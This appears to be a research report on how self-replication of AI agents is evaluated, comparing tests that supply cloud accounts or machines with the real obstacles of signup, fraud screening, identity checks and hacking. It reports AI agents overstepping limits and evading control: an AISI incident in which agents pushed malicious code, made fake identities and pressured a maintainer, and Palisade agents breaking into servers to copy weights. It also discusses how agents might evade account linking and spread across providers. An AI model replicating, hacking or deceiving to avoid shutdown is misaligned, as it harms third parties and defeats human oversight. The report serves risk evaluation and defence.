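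The agent started in a folder that held its own code and weights, on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, enough to run two full copies at once. It didn't have to deal with a provider or pay for anything. It still had to identify its own components and start them correctly, which sometimes took more than 30 steps. In three trials, the Llama agent didn't know how to do this. For example, it failed to recognise that a working copy needs its own model process. In another failed run, an agent suspected that two programs were trying to use the same network port and shut down its own model, which ended the run.

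The team's first experiments came closer to replication across a network. An agent copied a compressed version of itself from one computer to another over a local connection, and both computers had mid-range GPUs. The researchers then moved to a single isolated machine for safety. They owned the hardware in both setups.

Pan and colleagues contrast their results with the low risk ratings that Google and OpenAI had given their own, stronger models, and conclude that existing systems have crossed a red line. Differences in the tasks explain part of the contrast. Registering with a cloud provider was one of OpenAI's three main tasks for o1, and the Fudan agents didn't have to do anything similar. They did have to copy themselves, which METR and OpenAI hadn't asked their agents to do. METR's task used GPT-J and OpenAI's used Mistral 7B, both as stand-ins for a model whose weights the agent didn't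 have. The Fudan team chose open models so that the copy would be complete and would keep working if a developer shut its servers down. Its results are therefore good evidence on the part of ARA in which a system installs its own weights on hardware, but they show almost nothing about how it would get the hardware.

In a second paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 systems, ten times each, with a setup that looks more like a cloud provider. The agent now had to log in to a service on the researchers' local network, which then started a new container with one GPU for the copy. The prompt contained the client ID (000000) and secret (999999) needed to log in.

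Pan and colleagues say they built a local service for ethical reasons. They modelled it on Google Cloud's, where access takes three steps. A customer registers to receive an ID and secret, exchanges these for a temporary token, and sends the token with each request for a machine. The researchers did the registration themselves and left the agent the other two steps, which take one web request each. They call this stage "resource acquisition" and place it beside METR's use of AWS in a table of comparable tasks. The comparison is fair, since METR also handed over the keys, but the label is too strong for either test because the agent received only what its testers had already set aside for it.

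Eleven of the 32 systems replicated at least once. The best systems, built on Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-32B, each succeeded in seven of ten trials, and one built on a model with only 14 billion parameters succeeded in three. The researchers made installation harder by leaving some necessary packages off the list that came with the agent's code, so the agent had to notice what was missing. The correlation between a system's success rate and its model's score on LiveBench, a broad test of language model ability, was 0.69, and no system whose model scored below about 39 replicated.

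Pan and colleagues suspect that earlier evaluators didn't bring out their models' full abilities. They may well be right. The Fudan agents plan three steps ahead and must list what they still lack before each action, and small changes in supporting software also made a large difference in METR's pilot. But better support for the agent can't account for steps the test leaves out.

### Tests inside a company's own systems

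Some researchers instead test whether an agent would copy itself without being asked. Two 2025 papers, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* and *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, describe such tests on Kubernetes, software that runs and manages containers across a cluster of machines. In the first, the instructions never mention replication. The agent gets an ordinary job on the cluster, and the researchers watch whether heavy load or a shortage of resources leads it to start copies of itself. In the second, the agent gets similar jobs, such as balancing traffic between servers, and has access to file systems, operating manuals and past logs.

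The supplied access is part of the scenario here, not a shortcut, because a company that puts an agent in charge of its servers has to give it permission to start new ones. The agent would face signup, verification and abuse screening only if it tried to move to a provider where the company had no account. Leaving out those steps doesn't weaken the tests for the risk they address, which is an agent making unwanted copies within its owner's systems. But the results can't be applied to an agent that starts with no access.

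### SOCK and the missing purchase

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) is meant to be a standard benchmark for self-replication. Its five tasks run in containers on one machine. The agent must copy its own code into the current folder, start a new process, leave a hidden process running after the original has finished, schedule a program to restart at intervals, and copy its code into a neighbouring container. The agent has an unrestricted command line but no account with any outside company.

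Eight models attempted all five tasks and completed 26 of the 40 model-task combinations, or 65 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.5 completed all five tasks. Grok 4 completed three, and GPT-5 and the three Claude models each completed two.

These are low scores for strong models on tasks that mostly take a few commands. Raizada and colleagues don't separate refusals from failed attempts, and some models may have declined to install hidden processes. The benchmark's overall score is even harder to interpret. For each task, it multiplies factors for success, depth of replication, speed, stealth and reasoning, with a penalty for using too much computing power. It then takes the geometric mean across the tasks, which falls steeply if any value is close to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed every task but came last with 7.58, because it was slow and used too much computing power on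 two of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two tasks and tied for first with 52.76.

The copies are also less complete than Fudan's. Most of the eight models are available only through their developers' servers, so an agent that copies "its code or binary" copies only the program that calls the model.

Raizada and colleagues acknowledge the gap more openly than most. They write that many of the riskier ways of persisting would require an agent to acquire computing power, and therefore money, and they call this ability central. They left it out because simulating financial access and purchases from outside suppliers was too complex. Their scale of replication levels also omits it. The scale runs from copying a file, through copying to neighbouring containers and remote machines, to spreading across networks. The hardest task in the suite reaches level 2 of 5. An agent could reach the top level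 using machines that somebody else had provided or that it had broken into, without ever buying computing power.

### Fewer supplied accounts, and less to rent

| Test | What the agent received | Skipped steps left to the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot, 2023 (AWS tasks) | AWS account and access key | None | 0 of 8 runs complete |
| Anthropic, Claude 3, March 2024 | A funded AWS account in the full tasks; a ready-made GPU machine in a simplified one | None | Failed at least 3 of 5 tasks |
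| OpenAI, GPT-4o, August 2024 | API access to an Azure account | None | 0 per cent in 100 trials |
| OpenAI, o1, December 2024 | A GPU machine for the Docker task, a browser for Buy GPU | Cloud signup, in one of three main tasks | No main task passed |
| Pan and colleagues, December 2024 | A machine with room for two copies | None | 9 of 10 and 5 of 10 trials |
| Operator, January 2025, reported by Dataconomy | A browser | Cloud signup | 60 per cent |
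| OpenAI, o3-mini, January 2025 | A terminal, with a GPU where needed | Probably none | No main task passed |
| Pan and colleagues, March 2025 | Login details for an imitation cloud | None | 11 of 32 systems succeeded at least once |
| Raizada and colleagues, September 2025 | Containers on one machine | None | 26 of 40 model-task pairs |

These tests now supply cloud accounts less often, but agents aren't opening their own accounts instead. Up to August 2024, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI all gave agents working accounts with commercial providers. From December 2024, evaluators mostly supplied the machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), which tests whether agents can spread by hacking, continues this pattern. One variant gives the agent a username, a password and administrator rights on the target. Other 2026 suites may well work differently.

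Supplying a machine removes more of the work than supplying an account. METR's agents had to choose a machine, start it and save a key pair. An agent given a second container on the same network doesn't have to do any of this, and it also has no bill to pay or quota to raise.

The success rates in the table rose from zero in METR's pilot to 90 per cent in the first Fudan paper, about sixteen months later. Models improved a great deal over that time, but the tests also got easier in the ways this report covers. Nobody ran the same agent on both kinds of test, so the figures can't separate the two effects. A fair comparison would start a Fudan agent with an empty AWS account, and then start it at the AWS signup page.

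## The case for giving agents working accounts

Evaluators have four separate reasons for supplying accounts, and none depends on accounts being easy to open. One reason assumes that opening an account is hard, since an agent that fails at signup can't be tested on the rest of the task.

### One failure that hides the others

In a hypothetical suite of five tasks, an agent has to start a rented machine, install a model on it, fine-tune the model, copy itself to a second machine, and keep both machines running for a week within a budget. If each task begins at a cloud provider's signup page and the agent never gets past that page, all five score zero, and the evaluators learn only that the agent failed to sign up.

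The table below gives invented success rates, in per cent, for three successive models. Model B is much better than Model A at everything after signup, but neither can sign up. Model C is identical to Model B except that it completes signup four times in five.

| Task | A, account supplied | B, account supplied | A or B, signup required | C, signup required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a machine | 80 | 90 | 0 | 72 |
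| Install a model | 40 | 80 | 0 | 64 |
| Fine-tune it | 10 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Copy itself | 20 | 60 | 0 | 48 |
| Run for a week | 0 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Average | 30 | 60 | 0 | 48 |

When agents must sign up for their own accounts, the average stays at zero from A to B, although B is twice as good at the rest of the work. The average then jumps to 48 when a single ability improves. Anyone relying on that suite would think the danger had appeared suddenly, when most of it had built up earlier.

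METR had this worry in the 2023 pilot and repeated it when it asked outsiders to submit new tasks. *Bounty*, its call for submissions, which it marked out of date in March 2024, asks for tasks on which agents get stuck in different ways. METR didn't want authentication to block agents on every task, nor browsing or knowledge of machine learning. It also wanted difficulty to be spread fairly evenly, so that evaluators could extrapolate from gradual gains.

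A suite blocked at signup can also give false reassurance. In an example protocol for measuring the risks of autonomous agents, METR (2024) sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a human, from one minute to 256 hours. The agent's average success rates at each level add up to a total, L, and its "horizon" is 4^L minutes. METR thought that a horizon below one hour made a substantial risk of catastrophe (above 0.1 per cent) unlikely. If every task in a suite began with a failed signup, L would be zero and the horizon one minute, so any agent would be judged unlikely to pose a substantial risk, however capable it was. The protocol includes checks that should catch this. Somebody has to read each failed run to find out why it failed, and success rates should approach 100 per cent as the tasks get easier.

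The diagnostic argument supports giving agents working accounts in most tasks, but evaluators who do so in every task need some other justification. If one task in five began at the signup page, the other four would be as informative as before, and the evaluators would also learn whether the agent could open an account. OpenAI did roughly this with Buy GPU, one of its three main tasks for o1.

A signup task would probably also need its own scoring. METR uses average success rates because its tasks are mostly routine jobs that an agent must do reliably, dozens of times in a row. Opening an account only has to work once, because an agent refused by nine providers can still run on a tenth that accepts it.

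Another weakness is in how evaluators classify failures. METR's (2024) guidelines for drawing out a model's full abilities distinguish real limitations from "spurious" failures, which evaluators should repair or even count as successes. One of METR's examples of a spurious failure is a service that detects bot-like patterns and blocks the agent. That classification makes sense if the task is, say, to research a company, because the block reveals little about the agent's research skills. But in a replication test, the block is one of the things that might stop the agent in the real world, where no evaluator would repair it. METR describes spurious failures as ones that a little training, better supporting software or a bug fix could easily remove. Much of the disagreement is about whether a cloud provider's abuse screening fits that description, and calling the block a bug assumes that it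 does.

### What a failure with a good account proves

The second argument is that testing an agent with a working cloud account puts an upper limit on how often it would succeed without one. Having to open the account first adds a step, which can't raise the agent's chance of success. If it installs a model in 5 per cent of attempts with the account, it would do so in at most 5 per cent without one, and the evaluators can conclude this without testing signup.

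A test with a supplied account gives an upper bound on what the agent could do only if that account is at least as good as any the agent could get for itself. A new AWS account with no GPU quota may not be, since an agent could fail there and then do better at a smaller provider that rents GPUs to new customers. An access key with narrow permissions or a low spending cap could cause the same problem. Anthropic's instruction that accounts be funded and approved in advance makes its tests less realistic but much better as a bound.

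The other condition is that the agent needs a cloud account to get more computing power. An agent that fails the AWS task because it can't use the command-line tool might still manage to copy itself onto a machine it has broken into, or one that a person has given it.

Even when both conditions hold, the bound applies only to the agent tested. Kinniment and colleagues write that their results don't cap the risk from the underlying models, since someone else could fine-tune them or build better software around them, and that the results give little assurance about the next generation. METR later asked evaluators to address part of this problem by declaring, at the end of a test, that they know of no easy way to dramatically improve the agent's performance.

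The argument also supports only a verdict of "not yet capable". Replication requires success at every necessary step, so failure at any one is enough for that verdict. A verdict of "capable" would need evidence on all the steps, and a test with a supplied account provides none on signup, verification or screening. If an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time with the account, its chance without one could be anything from zero to 90 per cent.

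Tests that supply working accounts skip signup and screening. Nobody needs to know how hard these steps are while agents fail the test, but the omission becomes a serious problem once agents start to pass. Signup and screening may then be the main obstacles left between an agent and a second machine, and evaluators will have spent years not measuring them. The test stops being informative just when a developer or government has to base a decision on it.

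METR presented its protocol as a conservative early warning. It wrote that the right response to a worrying score would often be to pause and build better tests, rather than take expensive precautions against a risk that might not exist. On this view, if an agent passes with a supplied account, the next step is to test whether it can sign up for one itself. But METR conceded that rewriting a test after a model has crossed the threshold could undermine public accountability, because developers would face intense pressure to design the new test to produce the result they wanted. It hoped that scrutiny by independent experts would help.

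METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 in August 2025 was more than twice the one-hour threshold in the 2024 protocol, although METR calculated the two horizons differently. The strongest models have therefore probably passed the stage at which they would fail even with working accounts, which had made their ability to sign up irrelevant. Because a signup test takes time to build and may need a provider's cooperation, it made sense to start work on one before agents passed the tests that supply accounts.

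### The trouble with using real signup pages

Some evaluators might want to test signup but feel that they can't, because a realistic test would have an agent open accounts with real companies. Under the account terms of GitHub, a site where many programmers share code, "a human must create your Account." An agent that completes the form by itself breaks this rule even if every detail it enters is true.

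The AWS customer agreement requires a valid email address and form of payment, and allows only one account per email address unless the service terms explicitly permit more. An evaluator could meet these requirements with their own email address and card. But evaluators normally repeat each task several times, and each repetition would need another email address and leave another account to close.

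Evaluators also have their own rules. In METR's 2023 pilot, overseers enforced limits on consent and legality. METR later asked for tasks in which the model can't do anything dangerous, illegal or "with real-world consequences". Opening an account with a live provider has real-world consequences, though they are usually small.

An incident in July 2026 showed that the consequences can be much larger. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents open internet access in a cybersecurity exercise, partly so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence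 of resulting harm.

Outsiders still had to do a lot of work. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) describes how a student in Texas warned the maintainer about the code, and the agent then used a second account to try to discredit him. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms, then worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

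The exercise didn't test signup, but it also revealed a practical problem for tests that do. An agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If that happened in a signup test, later runs would no longer measure whether an agent could open an account, because it could use an existing one. AISI now requires its evaluators to actively justify internet access, which was previously the default in its cyber tests.

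These are good reasons for caution, but they don't affect how hard signup is. Evaluators who leave out a step for legal or ethical reasons should report it as unmeasured, because it could still be decisive. Otherwise, readers may see a list of completed tasks and assume that the missing steps didn't matter.

The ethical limits also rule out the most informative part of the test. If an agent signs up with the evaluator's real name, card and phone number, the provider is screening a genuine customer, and a success shows mainly that the agent can complete forms. To learn whether the screening would stop an agent with no legitimate identity, the evaluator would have to let it use a false one, which the rules are meant to prevent. An imitation website avoids the ethical problem but has no real screening.

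The provider's consent would remove much of the legal and ethical difficulty of testing signup. A cloud company could agree to put an evaluator's applications through its ordinary checks, without warning the staff who review them, and then report where each one was stopped. METR's phishing task is a modest precedent, since its target had agreed to take part. Consent from one company wouldn't show how others screen their customers, and a company might not want the results published. Still, because providers can consent, law and ethics rule out only secret signup tests on unwilling providers.

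### When somebody has already opened the account

The last argument is that a supplied account may be the realistic starting point. METR defines the risk it tests for as an AI system that can carry out substantial harmful tasks from start to finish "without humans being the bottleneck". Humans can still be involved under this definition. The system might hire or manipulate people, and the person who starts it might be a criminal who has stolen the weights and fine-tuned the model for the purpose. Such a person could easily open a cloud account too. In this scenario, an evaluator who supplies the account is doing what the criminal would do, and making the agent sign up by itself would add an obstacle that the real agent wouldn't face.

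The agent might also start inside an organisation that already has accounts. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, discusses this possibility in a piece on METR's research into agents at AI companies. He traces the motive for an unauthorised deployment to training, in which developers reward models for attacking hard problems aggressively with any means they can find. More computing power is an obvious means. An agent that manages a company's servers, as in the Kubernetes tests, can get more computing power without a new account, and with access to an AWS management account it could open additional accounts.

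Both scenarios are plausible, and the usual objection to supplied accounts is much weaker for them, but they justify less than they seem to. An accomplice can easily provide the first account, but replication is dangerous because of the number of copies, and providers can close accounts. If the same person has to open a new account each time the agent expands or gets suspended, that person limits how far the agent can spread, and the case falls outside METR's definition. Unless the accomplice is unusually dedicated, the agent must eventually get accounts by itself or recruit more people to do it. A realistic test of this scenario would supply one account, cancel it halfway through, and observe what the agent did next. The tests described so far supply an account and leave it open.

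An insider has a different weakness, which is that the company pays for the machines, can watch what runs on them, and can switch them off. Unauthorised copies could still do serious damage before anyone noticed, particularly at an AI company, where they would be close to the weights and to the systems that train new models. But evaluators can't learn much about that danger from an agent with an empty AWS account, since an insider would have large quotas and established permissions, and would have to avoid colleagues and monitoring software. To keep running after the company cut it off, an insider would need a machine that the company didn't control, and to rent one it would have to sign up with a provider as a new customer.

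## The case that opening accounts is the hard part

People who think signup is the hard part of replication mostly argue that it is the step where someone is trying to stop the agent. Cloud providers lose money on fraudulent customers and employ people to keep them out, whereas nobody is trying to stop an agent from installing a model on a machine it has rented. These people think a test that supplies the account leaves out this opposition.

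Few people have defended this view at length. It appears mostly in online discussions and in the caveats that evaluators attach to their results. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post about agents that copy their instructions and memory files but no model weights, calls the technical side "pretty trivial". One reader, going by personal experience with models from early 2026, replied with the hypothesis that agents would have plenty of trouble registering for cloud services because websites are already good at detecting bots. In another discussion, about agents that turn to crime for money, a participant thought it would be hard to stop the crimes but relatively easy to stop the agents from buying computing power.

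*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that cites AISI's RepliBench suite, makes a more specific version of this argument. It says existing agents fall short of real replication in three areas: passing identity checks, keeping copies running reliably, and getting past realistic security. It also warns that agents could overcome these barriers within a few model generations.

RepliBench results from later in 2025 seem to weaken the case that opening accounts is the hard part. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the suite's 20 evaluations, while two models passed 60 per cent by summer 2025. RepliBench includes passing KYC checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The top models did best at getting money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto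 a machine and staying there, which is the opposite of what one would expect if signup were the hard part.

But AISI describes these tasks as simplified versions of the real actions, and thought the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. A simplified purchase probably doesn't include a fraud team that studies how the last agent got through. The results are good evidence that models could manage the procedure by 2025, but weak evidence about whether they could pass the screening.

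Security researchers have made a similar complaint about replication tests that involve hacking. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, who compared many test environments to "soft jelly" and expected less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes an October 2026 experiment in which one open model spread to all eight emulated devices in four of five trials. Every device had an open port that required no login, so Anthropic's researchers called the result an upper bound on real-world success. Neither case involved cloud accounts, but an open port makes a test easier for the same reason a supplied account does, because the model doesn't have to get past any access controls.

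### How a provider screens its customers

Providers keep their exact rules private so that fraudsters can't use them to avoid detection, but the general method is widely known. While an applicant fills in the signup form, the provider gathers information about their connection, device, phone number and card. No single item is strong evidence of fraud, since each can have an innocent explanation.

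| Signal | What raises suspicion | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | It belongs to a data centre, or abuse has come from it before | The applicant uses a company network or a privacy service |
| Device | The browser looks automated, or has already opened other accounts | Several people share a computer |
| Phone number | It is an internet number, or has verified other accounts | A small business makes its calls over the internet |
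| Payment card | It is prepaid, or its country doesn't match the other details | The applicant has just moved abroad |

Software combines the signals into a risk score. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, for example, shows the visitor no puzzle and gives the website a number between 0 (very likely a bot) and 1 (very likely a person), and the website decides how to respond. A provider will typically let low-risk applicants straight through, ask doubtful ones for further verification, and refuse the rest or pass them to a human reviewer. This probably explains why AWS describes its phone check only as possible, and why Latitude.sh's staff rarely review accounts by hand. Risk scoring also means that two equally capable agents could face different signups if one connects from a home and the other from a server.

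Providers also limit how many accounts can be opened from one address, device or card in a given period. Ordinary customers never notice the limit because they need only one account, but a replicating agent may need hundreds.

The zero GPU quota on a new AWS account also serves as screening. It caps how much a fraudulent customer can cost AWS before the first bill is due. When a customer requests more capacity, AWS can review them again, this time with some usage history.

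After signup, the provider can watch for failed payments, unusual workloads and complaints from other networks. A cardholder may dispute a charge weeks later, so an account that passed every check at signup can still be closed. Detecting replication itself would be harder. One forum commenter pointed out that its likely signs, such as new servers, outgoing file copies and automated account creation, also appear in legitimate software deployment. But the provider can close an unpaid account without knowing that the customer is an AI system.

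### An obstacle that changes

Providers can change how they screen accounts in response to abuse. When a provider finds that a group of abusive accounts got through, it can look for what they had in common and start checking for it, so a method that works for the first ten accounts may fail for the eleventh. Installing a missing software package doesn't have this problem, because an agent that has learned to do it can do so on every later machine.

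Opening an account also gives an agent less useful feedback than installing software does. Kinniment and colleagues noted that their agents could recover from some mistakes, especially when an error message was informative. Installation produces many such messages, but a provider that refuses an application often gives no reason, so the agent has to guess whether the problem was the card, the connection or something else.

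This limits what a single signup test can establish. If an agent opened an account in eight of ten attempts in March, that result would reflect one provider's rules at the time and a small number of attempts. It wouldn't predict the success rate after the provider had seen hundreds more. The reader who replied to *Personality Self-Replicators* was optimistic for this reason, expecting defenders to be able to study early failures before replication became widespread. That seems right for clumsy attempts, but a provider usually learns only from accounts it has identified as abusive, so it would learn very little from an agent that paid its bills and bothered nobody.

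How often a provider checks matters as much as how hard the check is. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) deals with a related problem, how a website can tell an AI agent from a simpler script, and its discussion of the burden checks impose applies here. A client might use a model to pass one challenge and do everything afterwards by script, so a single check at the start adds little to the effort of continued access. Repeated checks demand more of an abuser, but they also burden everyone else.

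### Losing many accounts at once

Suppose an agent runs a copy of itself in each of ten accounts, and each account has a 30 per cent chance of closure in a given month. If the closures are independent, the chance of losing all ten that month is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. If the accounts share a payment card and the provider closes them all together, the chance is 30 per cent. The agent keeps seven accounts on average after a month in both cases, but with the shared card it will probably lose them all within a few months.

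Real accounts fall somewhere in between, and providers try to move them towards the second case by linking accounts that share a card, phone number, device or pattern of behaviour, so that discovering one exposes the rest. Facebook has done this on a large scale with SynchroTrap, which its engineers described with researchers from Duke University in 2014. The system grouped accounts that did similar things at around the same time, and uncovered more than two million malicious accounts in a month.

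Copies of one model may be easier to link by behaviour than the members of a human fraud ring, who naturally vary more. The copies have the same weights and probably similar instructions, so they will tend to solve a problem in similar ways, perhaps even choosing the same machines and running commands in the same order. Nobody seems to have measured this for replicating agents, and an agent that knew it could be linked this way could try to vary its behaviour.

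Installation failures can be correlated too, since a bug in the agent's code affects every copy. But a bug that blocks installation on a new machine leaves existing copies running, while an account ban can shut down copies that had worked for months.

The obvious defense against a ban is to spread out. *On the Loose*, an essay on uncontrolled agents, predicts that groups of them will divide themselves among dozens of cloud companies or more. A participant in one of the forum discussions pictured dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security arrangements, and compared them to insurgent groups and hacker networks that governments have struggled to eliminate. Another replied that more agents would mean more chances of detection. Both are probably right. Separate cells would keep a single ban from shutting down the whole population, but each cell would have to open and pay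 for its own accounts, so the agents would have to get past screening many more times.

### Checks that need a person

Some checks need something an agent doesn't have. A KYC check may require a passport or driving licence, and some providers of these checks also compare the photograph with the applicant's face on camera. A more capable model will be better at reading documentation and fixing broken software, but it still won't have an identity document. It must either persuade a person to lend an identity or present a false one, and the provider can respond to false documents by checking them more closely, for instance against official records.

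RepliBench's know-your-customer (KYC) tasks suggest that AISI does not regard identity checks as an absolute barrier. Not every applicant has to pass one, since Latitude.sh accepts a purchase of credit instead and AWS's published signup steps don't include submitting an identity document. Identity checks would stop many agents if every provider used them, but a small customer can often rent a machine today without going through one.

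### Customer identification in US law

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*, the companies and their foreign resellers would have had to run customer identification programmes and collect know-your-customer (KYC) information. The department was worried about foreign attackers who use American cloud services against critical infrastructure or national security, including by training large AI models. The rule would also have affected replicating agents, though they weren't its target, because a company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking every customer for some information.

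The proposal doesn't appear to have become law. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a database entry based on a March 2025 copy of the document, lists it as proposed but not enacted, and there is no sign of a final version since. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a separate set of controls, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. In National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, a lawyer concluded that once the Diffusion Rule was formally repealed, no US export control would restrict renting out cloud computing.

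That changed in part on 19 November 2026, when a new rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security took effect. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

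"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 750 H100s. The measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. An agent with a few eight-GPU machines would be far below the threshold, and it has no corporate headquarters in any country. The rule gives data centres a strong reason to find out who owns their largest customers, but the main changes Morrison Foerster lists don't include a general duty to identify people who rent a machine. An American provider that asks a small customer for a passport in late 2026 is mostly following its own policy.

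*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further, proposing that large cloud companies verify the identity of any customer who uses more than a set amount of computing power, record what the customer plans to do with it, log usage under that identity, and refuse unverified users above the threshold. This suits the training of a large model, which needs a lot of hardware in one place. A population of agents could use many small accounts, each below the threshold, so the scheme would constrain them only if providers also linked those accounts and added up their usage.

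### How much abuse providers tolerate

Critics can respond that providers aim for profit, and the most profitable amount of fraud is not zero. In a hypothetical example, a provider receives 100,000 applications a month, of which 2,000 are fraudulent.

| | Moderate screening | Strict screening |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraudulent applicants refused | 90 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Share of genuine applicants refused | 1 per cent | 10 per cent |
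| Fraudulent accounts opened | 200 | 20 |
| Genuine customers lost | 980 | 9,800 |

Strict screening keeps out another 180 fraudulent accounts but turns away another 8,820 genuine customers, or 49 for each extra fraudulent account blocked. Few companies would accept that trade unless each fraudulent account were very expensive. Most let some abuse through at signup and use quotas and monitoring to limit the damage. They set this tolerance for ordinary fraud, where 200 bad accounts are a modest loss. If one of the 200 belonged to a replicating agent, the harm might fall mostly on people other than the provider, which would have had little commercial reason to screen harder.

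The agent can also choose which providers to apply to. If 20 providers each have a 5 per cent chance of accepting it, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one accepts is about 64 per cent. AWS's strictness then matters less than that of the most lenient company with suitable hardware. In a forum discussion of replicating agents, one participant reported renting three machines with eight H100s each the week before, without any identity checks, which is enough hardware to run a large model. This is a single anecdote about a human customer, though, and a company that doesn't ask for ID may still have screened the payment card and internet connection for fraud.

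It is also generous to assume that providers' decisions are independent, because many websites buy their risk scores from the same few vendors. Whatever made one provider suspicious may well make the next one suspicious too.

Finding a lenient provider works much better for one copy than for a thousand. At a 5 per cent acceptance rate, a thousand accounts would take about 20,000 applications. There aren't 20,000 companies that rent out GPUs, so the agent would have to apply to the same ones repeatedly, which is where limits on signup rate and the linking of accounts have the most effect. In the comments on *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation*, a critic argued that replicating agents would constantly be fighting off human attempts to detect and shut them down. Another commenter replied that they had "no doubt" defences would slow replication a lot, if people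 put them in place. Participants in the other discussion doubted that anyone could shut down every rogue agent, but thought it certainly possible to limit how large such an operation could grow.

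## The case that a replicating agent need not open accounts

A cloud provider can only screen an agent that applies to become a customer. People who hold the third view think a replicating agent would mostly not apply. It could break into machines, find a seller that does little to check its customers, use an account that somebody else opened, or copy a few text files and rely on a commercial model for the computing. If any of these works at scale, failing a test with a supplied cloud account no longer puts an upper limit on an agent's ability to replicate.

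METR's 2024 threat model, which it calls rogue replication, is broad enough to include agents that rent nothing. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* summarises the threat as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown, and an agent can acquire resources without renting them.

### Breaking into servers

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran the study just mentioned. In its basic test, an agent on one machine has to break into a second machine that hosts a deliberately vulnerable website, copy a model's weights there, and start the model. A run succeeds if the new copy answers requests.

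Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6 per cent). Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81 per cent). Palisade excludes refusals from these rates, which makes little difference for Claude but a large one for OpenAI's models. GPT-5 never succeeded. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of the 36 runs it didn't refuse (33 per cent), but it refused another 46, so its success rate over all 82 runs was 15 per cent.

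Palisade counted how many runs reached each step and found that the older models were already breaking in, so the rise from 6 to 81 per cent is not evidence that models had learned to hack. The table gives the percentage of runs, excluding refusals, that reached each step.

| Model | Took full control of the target | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100 | 22 | 6 |
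| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 86 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | 97 | 81 |

The improvement was in moving large files and getting a model to run after the break-in. METR's agents struggled with similar work in 2023, on machines they had been given access to. A target this weak therefore affects a test much as a supplied account does. It lets the agent get past the owner's defences nearly every time, so the result mostly measures what the agent can do afterwards.

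Palisade's researchers acknowledge that the targets were weak. Each had one easily exploited flaw, and none had the firewalls or intrusion detection that a company would normally run. The websites also stored a login for the whole machine, which real ones rarely do. The prompt told the agent which machine to attack, whereas on the open internet an agent would first have to find a server that it could reach and break into, with enough GPU memory and disk space for the model. The researchers think this search is probably the main bottleneck, but they didn't test it.

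The Claude and GPT agents copied Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from Alibaba, rather than themselves, because their own weights were on their developers' servers. Some open models did copy themselves. The best was Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single A100 GPU and succeeded in 16 of 48 runs.

Palisade also started that model once on a machine in Canada and did not intervene. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. The agent opened no accounts, but Palisade had rented all four machines from commercial cloud companies and was willing to have them used this way.

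In a separate, contained version of this experiment, Qwen3.5-122B's success rate at producing a working copy fell along the chain, from 19 per cent of runs against the first target to 9 per cent against the second and 6 per cent against the third. Low rates matter less here than in ordinary work because a copy can keep trying. At 6 per cent, it would need about 17 attempts on average for each new copy, which would take less than a day at an hour per attempt. But it would also need a steady supply of vulnerable GPU servers, and every failed attempt could alert an owner.

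Owners are often slow to notice intruders. Palisade cites a median of ten days for companies to detect one, while a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. The ten days may not apply to a replicating agent, though. Copying the larger Qwen model means transferring about 119 gigabytes of weights, and somebody who pays for an expensive GPU may well notice that it is busy. But large transfers and busy GPUs are routine at a company that trains AI models.

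Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using such agents than about AI going rogue. Palisade's analysis partly supports them. A criminal can download an open model and start it anywhere, whereas a rogue frontier model would first have to get its weights out of its developer's servers, or recreate them, and then find much more hardware.

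### A worm that brings its own model

Traditional computer worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop them by patching the flaws those attacks exploit. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine it targets.

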